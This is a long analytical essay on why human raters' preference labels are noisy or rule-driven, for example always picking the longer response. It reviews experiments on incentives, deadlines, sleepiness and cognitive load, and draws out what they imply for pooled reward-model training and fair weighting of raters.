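Higher stakes reduce mistakes in the way the theory describes only if people try harder when more is at stake and trying harder helps. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested both steps in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some students could earn 130 shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer. Running the experiment in Kenya made it possible to offer others 13,000 shillings, which was more than the median student's monthly income.

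The researchers chose problems that people are known to get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5, but most people first think it costs 10. In another, participants use the rate of breast cancer and the accuracy of a test to estimate how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. In the version with percentages, the right answer is about 8%, and people usually guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. In a third, participants choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. The researchers used both an abstract version and one about checking ages in a bar.

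| Problem | Seconds per question, small bonus | Seconds, bonus 100 times larger | Correct, small bonus | Correct, bonus 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% |
| Rare events, in percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% |
| Rare events, in whole numbers with a diagram | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, in a bar | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% |

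The students tried harder when the bonus was large, spending about 40% longer on each question across all the tasks. But accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount only on the puzzles in the first row. In a further task, an irrelevant number pulled students' estimates towards it just as strongly with the large bonus.

The theory predicts a much larger effect. In the simple case without a prior lean, someone who finds the better option 51% of the time has an s·d/κ of 0.04. Multiplying the stakes by 100 raises this to 4, which gives a 98% chance of finding it. People may not value 100 times the money 100 times as much, but even if they value it only ten times as much, someone who started at 60% should reach 98%. The simple formula doesn't fit these problems exactly because they have tempting wrong answers, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large shortfall. Enke and colleagues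 conclude that their results cast some doubt on rational inattention as an explanation of biases.

A better explanation is that many students lacked the right idea rather than effort. Spending an extra minute on a question was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in correct answers. On the puzzles and the card problems, students rated their confidence at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although they got most of the answers wrong. A person who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to look for a different method, even if the prize is large.

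The experiment measured accuracy, which can differ from consistency. About half of all answers to the puzzles were the tempting wrong one. A student who gave that answer every time would be perfectly consistent, but would become less consistent when starting to doubt it.

The older evidence is similar. In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999), Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments and found that paying people, or paying them more, most often had no effect on average performance. It helped mainly on tasks where extra effort improves the result. Payment usually reduced the spread of answers, though, perhaps because fewer people answered carelessly. This partly supports the idea that higher stakes reduce noise, but the spread measures differences between people, and a group's answers can become more similar without any member becoming more consistent.

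### Larger prizes and different preferences

Problems with right answers are a poor model of a rater's tastes. For those, gambles are closer, and Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, also used very large stakes in Nairobi. They studied a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. With their larger prizes, the choices were:

- 10,000 shillings for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of 10,000, a 10% chance of 50,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
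- An 11% chance of 10,000 shillings, or a 10% chance of 50,000.

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. In the first choice, both options include an 89% chance of 10,000 shillings, which cancels out. That leaves an 11% chance of 10,000 against a 10% chance of 50,000, which is exactly the second choice. So a person should take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. Many people instead take the certain 10,000 in the first choice and the chance of 50,000 in the second, a pattern known as the Allais paradox.

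Some economists expected such deviations to disappear once enough money was at stake, but Allais thought large sums produced them, and the experiment supports him. Under expected utility, the same share of people would take the safer option in both choices. With the large prizes, 56.0% took it in the first choice and 31.8% in the second, a difference of 24.1 percentage points. With prizes a hundredth of the size, the shares were 14.8% and 5.1%, a difference of 9.8 points. Both differences are calculated from unrounded shares.

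This increase doesn't mean that people became noisier, because someone who values certainty for its own sake could make the same two choices every time and still violate the theory. Gneezy and colleagues show that random error cannot explain the result. Errors push percentages towards 50%, so at low stakes the true share preferring the certain prize is probably below 14.8%. The share in the second choice can't be less than zero, so the true difference is at most 14.8 points. At high stakes, errors would have pulled the first share down to 56.0% and the second up to 31.8%, so the true difference is, if anything, larger than 24.1 points.

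The experiment cannot show whether people became more consistent, because everyone playing for real money chose only once. But suppose someone used a Bradley–Terry model to infer strength of preference from the pooled choices. At low stakes, 85% of people took the gamble in the first choice, so the model would score the gamble 1.75 higher than the certain prize. At high stakes, 56% took the certain prize, so the model would score the certain prize 0.24 higher than the gamble. The inferred preference would be about a seventh as strong, although the prizes are a hundred times larger.

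People surely cared more about 10,000 shillings than about 100, but the larger prizes made many of them more cautious, and the group went from near agreement to an almost even split. Raising the prizes therefore changed people's utility gaps by different amounts, and reversed some of them, instead of multiplying them all by s. This makes money poorly suited to testing σ(s·d/κ) unless the researcher already knows which option each person should prefer.

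### Imaginary prizes and fixed fees

Researchers often save money by asking people to imagine the prizes. In the Allais experiment, the median person spent 136 seconds on a choice between large imaginary prizes, about as long as the 137 seconds spent when large prizes were real, and longer than the 118 seconds spent when prizes were real but small. If people thought carefully only when they had something to gain, their answers about imaginary prizes should have been quick and erratic. People were less cautious with imaginary prizes, though. In the second choice, 17% took the safer option when the large prizes were imaginary, compared with 32% when they were real.

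Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, looked directly at inconsistency among 1,727 participants, including students, professional investors and private clients of a German bank. Everyone received a fixed fee, and a randomly chosen group could also win money from one of their decisions. One task listed ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with the chance of the higher prize rising from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A person with stable preferences should switch from the safer to the riskier lottery at most once down the list, so switching back and forth suggests noise or confusion.

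The chance of winning money made no detectable difference to how many people switched back and forth. It also didn't make people's attitudes to risk more consistent across four tasks, and with one exception it didn't lengthen decision times. The stakes were moderate (the top prize in this task was about €46 for investors and a quarter of that for students), so larger sums might have an effect.

The type of participant mattered much more. About 7% of students and professionals switched back and forth, compared with 23% of the bank's private clients. Among the clients, people with less education and less financial knowledge switched more often. These people probably faced a higher κ, in the notation of rational inattention, because the list of lotteries was harder for them to understand, so we can't infer from their switching that they cared less about the money.

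Choices between money now and more money later give a similar picture. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2020) compared real and imaginary payments among 120 students in Seville and 721 people in rural Nigeria. Average patience was the same either way. With real payments, answers varied slightly more from person to person in Seville, but less on two of four measures in Nigeria. This evidence bears only loosely on noise, because answers may vary simply because some people are more patient than others.

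Surveys that ask people to choose between products or policies show more sign of an effect. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed nearly 60 studies that compared imaginary choices with real ones or with choices that had some real consequence. The results were mixed, but many studies found the same trade-offs in both settings once researchers corrected for differences in the slope β. In those studies, people seem to have had the same relative preferences in both settings but to have differed in how steeply they responded, which is roughly what rational inattention predicts. But habits, advertising and stock shortages, which surveys leave out, also affect choices in real stores and can change the estimated slope without any change in attention.

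### Keeping score without money

People can also care about an outcome that brings them no money. In *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013) studied the same mismatch as O'Donoghue and colleagues, in which people choose one of two gambles, one safe and one risky, but put a higher price on the other. Random error alone can explain this mismatch only if most people favour the same gamble in both tasks.

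When the gambles were imaginary, people chose the safe one 67% of the time but priced it higher only 40% of the time, which stable preferences with random errors cannot explain. Berg and colleagues then played out the gambles for another group, who saw whether they had won or lost but received only a fixed fee. This group chose the safe gamble 60% of the time and priced it higher just under 50% of the time, a gap small enough for random error to explain. The researchers suggest that people used the results to keep score, as they would in any game.

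However, playing out the gambles changed the pattern of people's contradictions but had little effect on how often they occurred, which was in 39% of cases instead of 41%. Each group made fewer than 150 choices, so the size of the change is uncertain.

A further set of experiments used points instead of money, with a rule that converted points into a chance of winning a prize. The researchers could reward cautious choices by making this rule nonlinear. In one pair of gambles, the first offered a 33 in 36 chance of 14 points (otherwise 2), and the second offered a 9 in 36 chance of 40 points (otherwise 4). Both average 13 points, but under the cautious rule the first is worth the same as a guaranteed 12.1 points and the second the same as a guaranteed 6.6, which gave people a strong reason to prefer the first.

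| What the conversion rule favoured | Contradictions, played out without pay | Contradictions, played out for money |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 40% | 16% |
| Neither | 46% | 37% |
| Risk-taking | 40% | 37% |

The fall from 40% to 16% is the best evidence in these studies that a real stake can make people much more consistent. But money made hardly any difference under the rule that favoured risk-taking, even though that rule also created large gaps (in the same pair, the gambles were worth 13.4 and 27.9 points). A plausible explanation is that many people found the cautious strategy easier to recognise and follow, so money helped only where people could already see what to do. The paid results come from an earlier experiment by the same team, so the paid and unpaid groups may also have differed in other ways.

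Nearly all these experiments measure something close to repeat consistency rather than repeat consistency itself. Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with tenfold prizes is an exception, and half of the students in it still switched choices. Students who were hedging would have no reason to stop because the stakes were higher.

### What a paid rater has at stake

A rater on a fixed fee earns the same whichever response they choose, so a higher fee doesn't give them any more to gain from choosing one over the other. Hackethal and colleagues paid some of their students a flat €9 and others a flat €3, with no chance of winning more, and the two groups chose in virtually the same way.

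Experiments with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, suggest the same. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts asked workers to put traffic-camera pictures in the order they were taken. Workers who earned more per set sorted more sets but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate apparently didn't feel generous enough to make them try harder.

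Bonuses for good work can be more effective. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), found that bonuses for quality improved workers' proofreading, but didn't help on tasks where more effort didn't lead to better work. They also found that many workers already believed a client might refuse to pay for poor work, so even a fixed fee gave them some reason to be careful. Preference labelling probably includes both kinds of task. A bonus might persuade raters to check a date or finish reading a long answer, but it is less likely to help them decide which of two jokes is funnier.

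These tasks have answers that a client can check, while a rater's own preference does not. If a developer pays a bonus for agreeing with a checker, the rater has a reason to predict the checker's choice. One can add this to the rational inattention formula. Let q be the chance that the checker prefers x, b the value of the bonus, and w how much the rater cares about giving their own view. Choosing x instead of y then raises the expected bonus by b·(2q − 1), and the log-odds of choosing x become

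(w·d + b·(2q − 1))/κ

Suppose κ = 1, the rater mildly prefers y (w·d = −0.5), and the checker has an 80% chance of preferring x. Without a bonus, the rater picks y 62% of the time. With b = 2, the rater picks x 67% of the time, and with b = 10, more than 99% of the time. The larger bonus makes the rater almost perfectly consistent in choosing the response they like less.

A rater can also have a stake in the outcome without a bonus. Haghani and colleagues describe public policy research in which people had reason to answer hypothetical questions truthfully if they believed their answers had more than a slight chance of influencing the decision. Someone rating an assistant they use every day may have a similar belief, while a contractor rating a product they will never use may not.

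Suppose both would gain 10 units from the better response, but the user thinks a label has a 20% chance of affecting the system and the contractor thinks it has a 2% chance. Their stakes in the label are then 2 and 0.2. If κ = 1 for both, the user picks the better response 88% of the time and the contractor 55% of the time. In pooled training, the user's labels would have more than seven times as much net influence, although both care equally about the result. If the two agreed on which response was better and the aim were to identify it, it would make sense to give the user even more influence through a larger reliability weight. If they disagreed, that weight would favour the user for being more confident that labels affect the system.

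## Distraction, sleepiness and decisiveness: noise that is not about the options

Some experiments change what a person stands to gain from a choice by offering a bonus or a larger prize. Others keep the options and prizes the same but give people a memory task, set a deadline or test them at an inconvenient hour. If people choose less consistently under these conditions, it is hard to attribute the difference to how much they care about the options.

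### A second task and a deadline

Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018), in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, had people make choices while doing an n-back task. This task requires people to follow a stream of items and report whether the current one matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier, which leaves less memory for weighing the options. The three experiments covered gambles, choices between money now and more money later, and games in which the payoff also depends on another player.

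Random errors pull percentages towards 50%, so a rise in risky choices from 40% to 45% could reflect either more noise or a greater taste for risk. The researchers therefore fitted a model with one parameter for what a person prefers and another for how consistently the person chooses it. In all three experiments, the second task mainly lowered consistency rather than changing preferences, both for the group and for individuals.

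Two of the researchers later used the same approach to study deadlines. Olschewski and Rieskamp, in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, had 43 current and former students in Basel choose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds for each choice and once with 2. Their model values a gamble by its average payoff and its spread:

U = average payoff + a × standard deviation

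P(x over y) = Φ((U(x) − U(y))/θ)

A negative a means the person dislikes risk. Φ is an S-shaped curve much like σ, and θ is the amount of noise, so 1/θ corresponds to the slope β.

The students took the riskier gamble in 36% of choices without a tight deadline and in 40% with one. According to the model, this increase came from noisier choices rather than a greater taste for risk. The estimate of a hardly changed (from −0.38 to −0.40, well within the margin of error), while θ rose from 0.15 to 0.32, which means the slope fell by more than half.

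For a pair with a utility gap of 0.15 on the model's scale, this means that the same person, choosing between the same gambles for the same money, picks the better gamble 84% of the time without the deadline and 68% with it. Repeat agreement falls from 73% to 57%. The preferred option's net lead falls from 68 picks in 100 to 36, so the hurried labels would count for about half as much in pooled training.

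Such a result depends on the model, because any change in preferences that the formula for U can't express will show up as noise. A second experiment, with 60 students, included a check that depended much less on the model. In some pairs, one gamble was better whatever a person's attitude to risk. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, students chose it 3% of the time without a tight deadline and 10% with one. When it was the safer one, the rates were 17% and 22%. Time pressure therefore increased mistakes in both directions, which would be expected from noise but not from a change in attitude to risk.

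Some people also seem to have switched from weighing everything to comparing single outcomes, such as the worst result of each gamble. The estimated share who compared single outcomes rose from 4% to 23% in the first experiment, with a similar but less certain increase in the second. In both experiments, noise still rose after the researchers allowed for these simpler strategies.

### Choosing at the wrong time of day

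Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2014) used sleepiness as the disturbance in *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*. They surveyed students at two universities to find people who are naturally most alert in the morning or in the evening, and randomly assigned them to sessions at 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m. They didn't offer anyone the other time, and people turned up at similar rates whether or not the time suited them. Of the 202 who took part, 88 came at the wrong time of day for their type. These 88 reported less sleep the night before and felt sleepier than the others.

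Each person decided 50 times how to divide tokens between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be chosen. An equal split carried no risk. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one decision to the next, so people could often raise their average payoff by taking more risk.

The researchers measured consistency with an index named after the economist Sydney Afriat, which measures how severely choices contradict each other. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend each day. On Monday, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday, apples cost $2 and pears $1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $8 on Monday, so the shopper apparently preferred Monday's basket enough to pay $2 more for it. But Monday's basket would have cost only $8 on Tuesday, which implies that the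 shopper preferred Tuesday's basket. The contradiction disappears if each budget shrinks to $8, or 80% of its size, so the index is 0.8. A score of 1 means that some stable set of preferences could explain every choice.

Sleepiness made no detectable difference to this index. The index was above 0.9 for 83% of the sleepy group and 78% of the others, and a test comparing the two distributions gave a p-value of 0.78. The sleepy group did take more risk, on average valuing risky allocations about 4 percentage points more highly relative to their average payout.

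This is almost the reverse of the n-back result, where consistency fell and preferences stayed much the same. The sleepy people's riskier choices seem more likely to reflect a real change in attitude to risk than random misses of the safe split. Random misses would sometimes put more tokens in the more expensive account, which adds risk and lowers the average payoff, and the sleepy group made this mistake slightly less often than the others. The evidence for the change is only moderately strong, since it was no longer statistically significant among the smaller number of people whose index was close to 1.

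### Why the experiments disagree

Sleepiness may affect people differently from a second task, but another experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, Drichoutis and Nayga (2018) gave 178 students in Athens 60 token decisions each, of the same kind. Before every decision, half the students memorized an eight-digit number and the other half a single digit, and they could earn €9 for recalling it correctly. The long numbers made students worse at demanding arithmetic but had no effect on several measures of the consistency of their token choices, although the sample was large enough to detect small effects. So mental load and sleepiness had the same result when people did the same task.

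The type of choice probably matters a lot. A small change in someone's judgment can flip their choice between two nearly tied gambles. If the same person is dividing tokens along a budget line, that change moves the split by only a few tokens, and Afriat's index barely changes because it measures money wasted. Preference labels for AI systems are usually choices between two responses, so the experiments with pairs of gambles are the better guide to how distraction affects them.

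Other differences may have contributed. An n-back task needs constant attention, while someone can rehearse a number in the background. The sleepy students were only mildly sleepy and had no time limit on their decisions. Raters late in a shift may be much more tired, and some may become more consistent by falling back on a simple rule.

### How lasting decisiveness is

A deadline can halve a person's slope for an hour, but people may still differ in their usual slope. Calling someone decisive implies that they would choose more consistently than others next month as well as today. If such differences last, a developer could measure each rater's decisiveness once and correct for it.

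*On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this works for two indices, Afriat's index and the largest share of a person's choices that fit together without contradiction. In the main experiment, 148 people divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates. Everyone did the task twice with a diagram, twice with a slider and twice with a list of possible splits.

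The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people. It would be 1 if each person got the same score every time, and 0 if a person's first score didn't help predict the second. By a common standard, values above 0.75 are good and values below 0.5 are poor. Reliability ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 when the format stayed the same. Between formats it was 0.28 to 0.41, so a person who looked consistent with a slider often looked less consistent with a diagram. When 97 of the participants returned about five months later, reliability over the whole period was 0.51 for Afriat's index and 0.53 for the other index.

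With a reliability of 0.51, the best forecast of someone's next score is about halfway between their last score and the group average. If the average is 0.90 and a rater scores 0.98, the forecast is 0.94. A developer who used 0.98 instead would overstate how unusual the rater is. In the data Nitsch and colleagues analysed, which included five earlier datasets, a person's own score was about half as accurate as the group average at predicting their other score.

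Low reliability can mean that the measurements are noisy or that people don't differ much. Nitsch and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Most people scored close to the top, and letting them revise some of their choices made the scores no more reliable. This counts against using these indices to pick out decisive people, but it doesn't show that no such people exist. Harder choices might produce a wider range of scores, and the researchers suggest adding time pressure.

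A person's slope can also change while their preferences stay the same. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* compared people's choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later across three sessions, one in an ordinary laboratory and two in virtual reality. People's discounting of later payments was very stable, with a reliability of 0.91, but the group's slope was higher in one of the virtual reality sessions than in the other two sessions. If a developer measured a rater's slope in a single session, the result would depend partly on the session.

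### Schooling, age and income

Even if individual scores are unreliable, groups can differ on average. Economists came across such differences while studying whether people who do well on cognitive tests are more willing to take risks.

Random errors alone can make cognitive ability look related to risk aversion. Suppose someone who cares only about average payoffs faces a list of ten choices and prefers the safe option in three of them. If they choose wrongly 20% of the time, they will pick the safe option 3.8 times on average instead of three, and look cautious. On another list, where they prefer the safe option in seven choices, the same error rate gives 6.2 safe picks instead of seven, and they look fond of risk. In a 2016 study of a large sample of Danes, Ola Andersson and colleagues changed the direction in which random choices would bias the results. This let them make people with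 lower cognitive test scores look either more or less risk-averse than others. They concluded that cognitive ability was related to random choice rather than to attitudes to risk.

A later meta-analysis, *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), compared the same two explanations across many studies and reached the conclusion in its title. The pattern also holds beyond gambles. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, Witzig (2024) asked 300 people to choose between taking money for themselves and giving it to someone else, and found less noise in the choices of those who scored higher on tests of reflection and numeracy.

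Alekseev, Glenn Harrison, Morten Lau and Don Ross estimated how much money Danish adults lost through noise in their choices between gambles (a chapter of Alekseev 2018, *Essays in Behavioral Labor and Welfare Economics*). The losses were small by everyday standards but considerable relative to the stakes. Older, less educated and poorer people lost more. The German bank's clients showed a similar pattern for education.

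The result for income is especially hard to reconcile with the view that consistency reflects caring. A given prize usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so if consistency mainly reflected how much the prize mattered, poorer people should have lost less through noise. However, these are only associations, and how much people lose through noise depends on the size of their mistakes as well as the number.

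Another chapter of Alekseev's dissertation complicates the findings about cognitive tests. In a laboratory experiment that estimated ability and motivation separately, differences in test scores came mostly from motivation. People with low scores may therefore make noisy choices partly because they don't much care about doing well in experiments. They could still care which option they get, as a rater might who finds the labelling tedious but depends heavily on the finished assistant.

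### The effect on social groups

The Danish results don't show how noisy a given group of raters will be when comparing chatbot responses, and an attempt to predict inconsistency from raters' traits in AI preference data failed. But if slopes differ between groups, pooled training will shift influence from one group to another.

Suppose 100 raters with more schooling have a slope of 2 and prefer a technical explanation, while 100 with less schooling have a slope of 1 and prefer a plain one. The utility gap between the two explanations is one unit for every rater. The first group picks the technical explanation 88% of the time and the second picks the plain one 73% of the time, so the technical explanation gets 57.5% of the picks and the higher learned reward. If everyone's preference counted equally, the result would be a tie. The table shows how many raters the second group would need for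 a tie under each of three methods.

| Method | Raters with slope 1 needed to balance 100 with slope 2 |
|---|---|
| Find out what each person prefers and count people equally | 100 |
| Pool the labels | 165 |
| Pool the labels and weight each one by its rater's slope | 330 |

An explicit reliability weight doubles the number that pooling already requires. If the second group's noise comes from small print, an unfamiliar interface or a deadline that suits faster readers, the developer is penalizing people for a difference it partly caused.

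### Discounting a label without discounting the person

A label from a distracted rater carries less information about what the rater prefers. If the two possible preferences are equally likely beforehand and the utility gap is one unit, a single pick matches the rater's true preference with 88% probability when the rater's slope is 2 and 73% when it is 1.

As with the user and the contractor, this justifies unequal weights when the raters want the same thing. The correct weight for each label is the log-odds that it is right, which is 2 for the steady rater and 1 for the noisy one.

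When raters want different things, a developer has to work out what each person prefers and then decide how much each person's preference should count in the final system. It makes sense to rely less on noisy labels when working out what someone prefers, but noise is no reason to count that person's preference for less. An election official who finds a smudged ballot has to look harder to see which candidate the voter marked, but once that is clear, the vote counts in full. Pooling labels combines the two steps, so people whose preferences are harder to determine get less say in the final system.

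The natural remedy is to collect more labels from noisy raters. If someone with a slope of 1 answers the same question five times, with independent errors, the majority of their answers will favor the response they prefer about 88% of the time, about as often as a single answer from someone with a slope of 2. The developer can then count each person once. Collecting more labels costs more, and raters who remember their earlier answers won't make independent errors. Varying the questions or letting people rate when they are rested may work better.

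Repetition helps only if the noisy labels still favour what the person prefers. Olschewski and Rieskamp's results suggest that they do, since hurried people had much the same average attitude to risk as before, but Witzig's experiment suggests that they sometimes don't. For some participants, Witzig replaced each amount of money with an arithmetic problem, such as two numbers to add. These participants responded less to changes in the amounts, as one would expect with more noise, but they also gave money to the other person significantly more often.

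The sums had a similar effect when people only had to say which of two numbers was larger, so the extra generosity probably came from how people perceived the numbers rather than from greater concern for others. Asking someone distracted in this way five times would make a developer more confident in the wrong answer. The sleepy students' attitude to risk seems to have changed without any fall in consistency, so a reliability weight based on consistency would not discount their labels.

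A developer who intends to count everyone equally can still lose a noisy rater's view when estimating it. Many statistical methods, including hierarchical models like the one Olschewski and Rieskamp used, combine a person's data with the group average and rely more on the average when the person's data are noisy. This usually makes the estimates more accurate overall.

Suppose the average rater prefers x by one unit, but one rater's labels suggest they prefer y by one unit. If the model gives that rater's labels a weight of 0.8 and the average a weight of 0.2, it estimates that the rater prefers y by 0.6. If the labels are noisy and get a weight of only 0.3, it estimates that the rater prefers x by 0.4. The rater then counts as a full supporter of the response they like less. This matters most for minorities with unusual preferences. A developer who tracked the uncertainty in each estimate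 would at least know which raters to ask again.

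## Raters who follow a simple rule

Distraction usually makes raters less consistent. But raters who stop trying altogether can become more consistent, because they may replace judgment with a rule that takes almost no effort, such as always picking the longer response.

### Good enough answers

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for settling on something good enough. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys. To answer a question properly, a person has to understand it, search their memory, form a judgment and match it to one of the available answers. Some people search and judge carelessly, and others skip these two steps. Krosnick argued that people are more likely to do either when the question is difficult, when they are less able to answer it and when they have little motivation.

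People who satisfice may take the first option that seems acceptable, agree with any statement, endorse the status quo, give every item in a list the same rating, say "don't know" or pick at random. Picking at random makes their answers less consistent, but most of the other shortcuts make them more consistent.

Identical ratings can even produce a perfect score on a standard measure of a questionnaire's reliability. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely people's answers to k related questions go together:

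α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of people's total scores)

Suppose each person gives all ten questions the same rating, but that rating varies from person to person. If each question has variance v, the total score has variance 100v, so Cronbach's α = (10/9) × (1 − 10v/100v) = 1. The questionnaire looks perfectly reliable, even though people may have answered without reading most of the questions.

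### Shortcuts at the start of a survey

Raters might start out careful and fall back on simple rules as they get tired. Survey researchers have mostly looked for fatigue by estimating the slope β at each point in a questionnaire. They have worried about fatigue since 1994, when Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found that people's answers became much noisier over a survey of up to 16 choices.

Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, looked for the same effect in five travel surveys from Britain, Denmark, Australia and the United States. Each person made between 8 and 16 choices, in random order so that the difficult choices didn't all come at the same point. The slope showed no clear downward trend in any survey. In one group of 1,110 people in Atlanta, the slope was 23% higher at the eighth choice than at the first, which suggests they were still learning the task.

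The sharpest fall was among 1,725 non-commuters in the Danish survey, whose slope dropped by 65% between the first choice and the second and then partly recovered. The drop came too early for fatigue to explain it. In the first question, so many people picked the route on the left that travel time had no statistically significant effect on their choices. A model that allows for a general lean to the left can predict such choices fairly well, which produced the steep slope. After the first question, the lean weakened and choices became harder to predict, so people looked less consistent even though they were paying more attention to what the routes offered.

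Earlier studies that Hess and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. Caussade and colleagues (2005) found learning over the first nine choices and fatigue after that, while Savage and Waldman (2008) found that answers got worse during an online survey but not a postal one. Preference labelling can involve hundreds of comparisons, so surveys with 16 choices are weak evidence about the end of a long shift. A constant slope also doesn't prove that people are still trying, because someone who switches from judging to following a rule may be just as predictable as before.

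### Always the cheapest route

The Danish survey also includes people who seem to have followed one rule throughout. *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data* (Hess, Rose and Polak, 2010) analysed the survey's 2,197 respondents, most of whom made eight choices between a cheaper route and a faster one.

Each choice indicates how much a person values their time. If the faster route saves half an hour and costs 20 kroner more, someone who takes it values an hour at 40 kroner or more. Someone who pays that rate in one question but refuses a lower rate in another is being inconsistent. The researchers checked everyone's answers for such inconsistencies.

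| Pattern of choices | People | Without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cheapest route | 349 | 349 |
| Always the fastest route | 125 | 125 |
| Always the same side | 24 | 0 |
| None of these | 1,699 | 545 |

Someone who always takes the cheapest route never agrees to pay for time, so they can't contradict themselves. Someone who always takes the fastest route can't either. These two groups made up 22% of all respondents but 47% of those who passed the test. Everyone who always picked the same side failed, because the cheaper route was sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

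Keeping only the people who passed would therefore distort the results. The full sample valued an hour at 38 kroner, while those who passed valued it at 28. The single-feature choosers account for the difference, since the 545 other people who passed valued an hour at 37 kroner.

Raters who follow a simple rule can also pass a test that repeats questions. In an older survey in South Yorkshire, 296 car and bus users chose 12 times between their usual transport and a new tram, and the last two questions were copies of earlier ones. On one copy 14% of people changed their answer, and on the other 5% did. But 103 people picked the same form of transport every time, so their answers to the copies always matched. Among everyone else, the rates were 22% and 8%.

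Those 103 people may have had a strong preference or lost interest in the survey. They may also have wanted to make a political point, since many respondents said noise from building the tram line had disturbed them. The researchers conclude that you generally can't tell these explanations apart without asking people more about how they chose.

### A rater who has read nothing

Suppose rater L glances at each pair of chatbot responses and picks the longer one. L makes the same choice whenever a pair is repeated, so L's repeat consistency is 100%. L's choices also contain no cycles, because if x is longer than y and y is longer than z, then x is longer than z.

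L's estimated slope, β, has no upper limit. If a researcher uses the difference in length, ℓᵢ, as the utility gap in pair i, the probability of all L's choices is the product of σ(β·ℓᵢ) over all pairs. Each ℓᵢ is positive, so a larger β always makes these choices more probable. Although L has judged nothing, all three measures rate L as perfect.

The slope is finite if the researcher takes the utility gaps from a scale that all raters share. If the longer response is better by one unit in 70% of pairs and worse by one unit in the rest, L's slope is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. This also misrepresents L, by making L look like an ordinary, rather noisy judge of quality.

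A few raters like L can have a large effect on pooled training. Suppose everyone else prefers the shorter of two responses with β·d = 0.5, and so picks it 62% of the time. If 10% of the raters are like L, the learned reward for the shorter response is higher by only 0.24 instead of 0.5. If 20% are like L, the longer response gets a slightly higher reward, although 80% of the raters prefer the shorter one.

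### Tests that expose a rule

The table compares L with a careful reader and with a rater who always picks the left-hand response. The careful reader has β·d = 2 in each pair (for the cycles, between neighbouring responses). The layout is random unless marked otherwise, and L guesses when two responses are equally long.

| Test | Careful reader | Always the longer | Always the left |
|---|---|---|---|
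| Repeats the answer, same layout | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeats the answer, sides swapped | 79% | 100% | 0% |
| Produces a cycle among three responses | 3% | 0% | 25% |
| Picks the better response, equal lengths | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the better response when it is shorter | 88% | 0% | 50% |

A developer who relied on repeats and cycles would rank L above the careful reader. Swapping the sides catches a rater who always picks the left response, but it doesn't catch L. This limits one recommendation in *Position*, where Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list randomized presentation order as the test for satisficing. They also point out that repeats can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that rater is consistently answering a slightly different question. L is an extreme case of this, since L consistently answers which response is longer.

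To detect L, a developer needs pairs in which the better response is not the longer one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a way to make them. The researchers take a response and create a longer version, padded mostly with filler, and a shorter version with part of the content removed. Both L and a careful reader will prefer the original to the shortened version, but only L will prefer the padded version to the original. A quality check that uses only complete and incomplete answers would therefore give L a perfect score.

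A few pairs in which the longer response is worse are enough to expose a rater who always picks the longer one. Even a noisy reader, who picks the better response only 62% of the time, would choose the longer, worse response in all five of five such pairs less than 1% of the time. Detecting a rater who relies on length only for difficult pairs would take many more pairs, and those would have to be difficult too.

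### Length, confidence and position in AI preference data

Real raters, even experts, lean towards longer responses. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was almost always the longer one, and the lawyers picked the better one 67% of the time. Twelve of them later judged 300 comparisons in which the researchers had replaced the weaker document with a new version longer than the better one. The better document's win rate in these comparisons fell from 70.3% in the first round to 43.7%.

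If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed between the rounds, the drop of 26.7 points counts the effect of length twice, because the better document went from being longer to being shorter. The benefit of being longer was then about 13.3 points, or about two thirds of the better document's original 20.3-point lead over an even split. Some of this effect may reflect sound judgment, since a longer legal document can contain more useful analysis. The new versions may also have differed in quality.

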